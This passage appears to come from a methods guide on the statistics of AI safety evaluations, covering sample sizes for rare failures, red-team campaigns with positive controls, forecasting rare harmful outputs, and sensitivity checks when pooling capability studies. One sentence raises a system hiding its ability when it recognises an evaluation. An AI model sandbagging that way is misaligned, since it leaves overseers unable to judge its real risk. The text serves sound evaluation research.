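[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows how many independent runs Kaur finds necessary.

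| Elevated failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Clean runs to reduce its odds tenfold | Clean runs to reduce its odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required reduction in the odds that a system is unsafe depends on the decision. If releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the developer needs a hundredfold reduction. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Even with 100,000 runs, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such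 rare failures.

The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% predicts about five failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test outweighs a failure that proves the system can do something catastrophic. Kaur treats whether the system has that capability as a separate question, on which a clean test provides little evidence.

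Better elicitation can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a skilled team would expose a dangerous capability in 90% of its campaigns against a system that has it, and raise a false alarm in 10% of its campaigns against a system that doesn't. One campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds of danger by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. By Kaur's calculation, matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results when the elevated failure rate is 0.1%. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the team chooses each prompt in light of the previous answers.

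The 90% detection rate has to come from a *positive control*, which tests the same procedure on a system known to have the capability. If the team succeeded in 9 of 10 such campaigns, the one-sided 95% lower limit for its detection rate is 61%. At that rate, a clean campaign reduces the odds by a factor of 2.3. The control would also be misleading if the system under test hides its ability when it recognises an evaluation and the control system does not.

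In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to get more information from each query. A query the model refuses today may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for every test query and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls approximately linearly as ψ increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries.

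When forecasting the highest probability among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse forecasts. Across all the settings for this type of forecast, 34% of its forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are useful for finding risks before release, but they are not upper limits, because about a third are too low. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse tests covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

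### Leaving out each study

A combined result that appears to support a safety claim needs further checks before anyone acts on it. For the success rate with harness 1 and 50M tokens, the bridge from C's logs gave an estimate of 26%, with a one-sided upper limit of 53%, below the threshold of 60%. The table shows the results when we leave out each study in turn.

| Study left out | Estimate | Upper limit |
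|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 53% |
| A | 30% | 62% |
| B | 22% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 92% |

If either A or C is left out, the upper limit is above the threshold. Leaving out A mainly reduces precision, which more runs with harness 1 could restore. Leaving out C replaces the bridge with an extrapolation from smaller budgets and more than doubles the estimate. The safety claim therefore depends on C and on the assumption that the harness effect is the same at every budget. If removing one study moves the limit past the threshold, the analyst should not say that several studies agree on the claim.

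The same check works for groups of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic stated that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. With a threshold of 10 hours, the decision would have depended on whether those five tasks were counted.

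### Predicting one study from another

The analyst can also leave a study out and predict its results from the others. If the observed count is outside the 95% prediction interval, the analyst should stop combining the studies and look for the difference in their protocols.

Comparing B's and C's logs at 10M tokens involves too few runs to test whether the harness effect is constant. If it is, C should have had about 8 successes by then, as B did, because both had 3 within 2.5M tokens. C's actual count must be between 3 and its final count of 12. The most extreme possibility, 3, would mean no new successes in C's 37 remaining runs compared with five in B's 37, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.054 for that difference. No possible count would therefore contradict the assumption at the 5% level, so passing this check would not support it. The analyst needs more runs before relying on the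 bridge.

### Varying priors and curves

A useful sensitivity check is to find where the decision changes. Another way to combine the three studies was to average C's result with the extrapolation from A and B, using a normal prior for the harness effect. With that method, the upper limit is below 60% only if the prior's standard deviation is less than about 0.57. Hardy and colleagues' data suggested a value close to 1, so the safety claim fails unless there is specific evidence that these two harnesses are unusually similar.

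The choice of curve can affect the result as much as the choice of prior. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the original confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide. Because the direction of the change depends on which horizon is used, a curve that gives a cautious estimate for one threshold may not do so for another.

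The analyst should list the plausible priors and curves before seeing the results. If some of them give an upper limit above the threshold and the data cannot rule them out, the combined result does not support the claim that the system is below the threshold. Averaging the upper limits would hide this disagreement.

### Simulating the whole analysis

An analyst can also test a single planned combination with simulations like those of Schuemie and colleagues and Seide and colleagues. The analyst chooses a true value, simulates data with the studies' actual numbers of runs, repeats the full analysis on each simulated dataset, and checks that the upper limit is at or above the true value in about 95% of the simulations.

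Pooling A and C fails this test badly. If their true success rates are 5% and 30%, θ is at least 30%, but the pooled upper limit reaches 30% only 14% of the time, so anyone relying on it would usually conclude that the system is less capable than it is under C's protocol.

The bridge performs better if its assumptions are correct. If the effect of harness 2 relative to harness 1 is instead 1 lower in log-odds at 50M tokens than at 2.5M, the upper limit covers the true rate only about 60% of the time, by the large-sample approximation. In the simulation, if C's true success rate within 2.5M tokens is 7.5%, C will record no successes at that budget in about 4% of repetitions, and the simple log-odds formula will have no finite answer. The analyst has to decide how to handle those cases before analysing the real data.

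If coverage is poor when the model's own assumptions hold, the method is unsuitable for samples of this size and the analyst should replace it. If coverage is poor under a realistic violation of those assumptions, such as a harness effect that changes with budget, the analyst should not combine the studies until a bridging run or other direct evidence rules out that violation.
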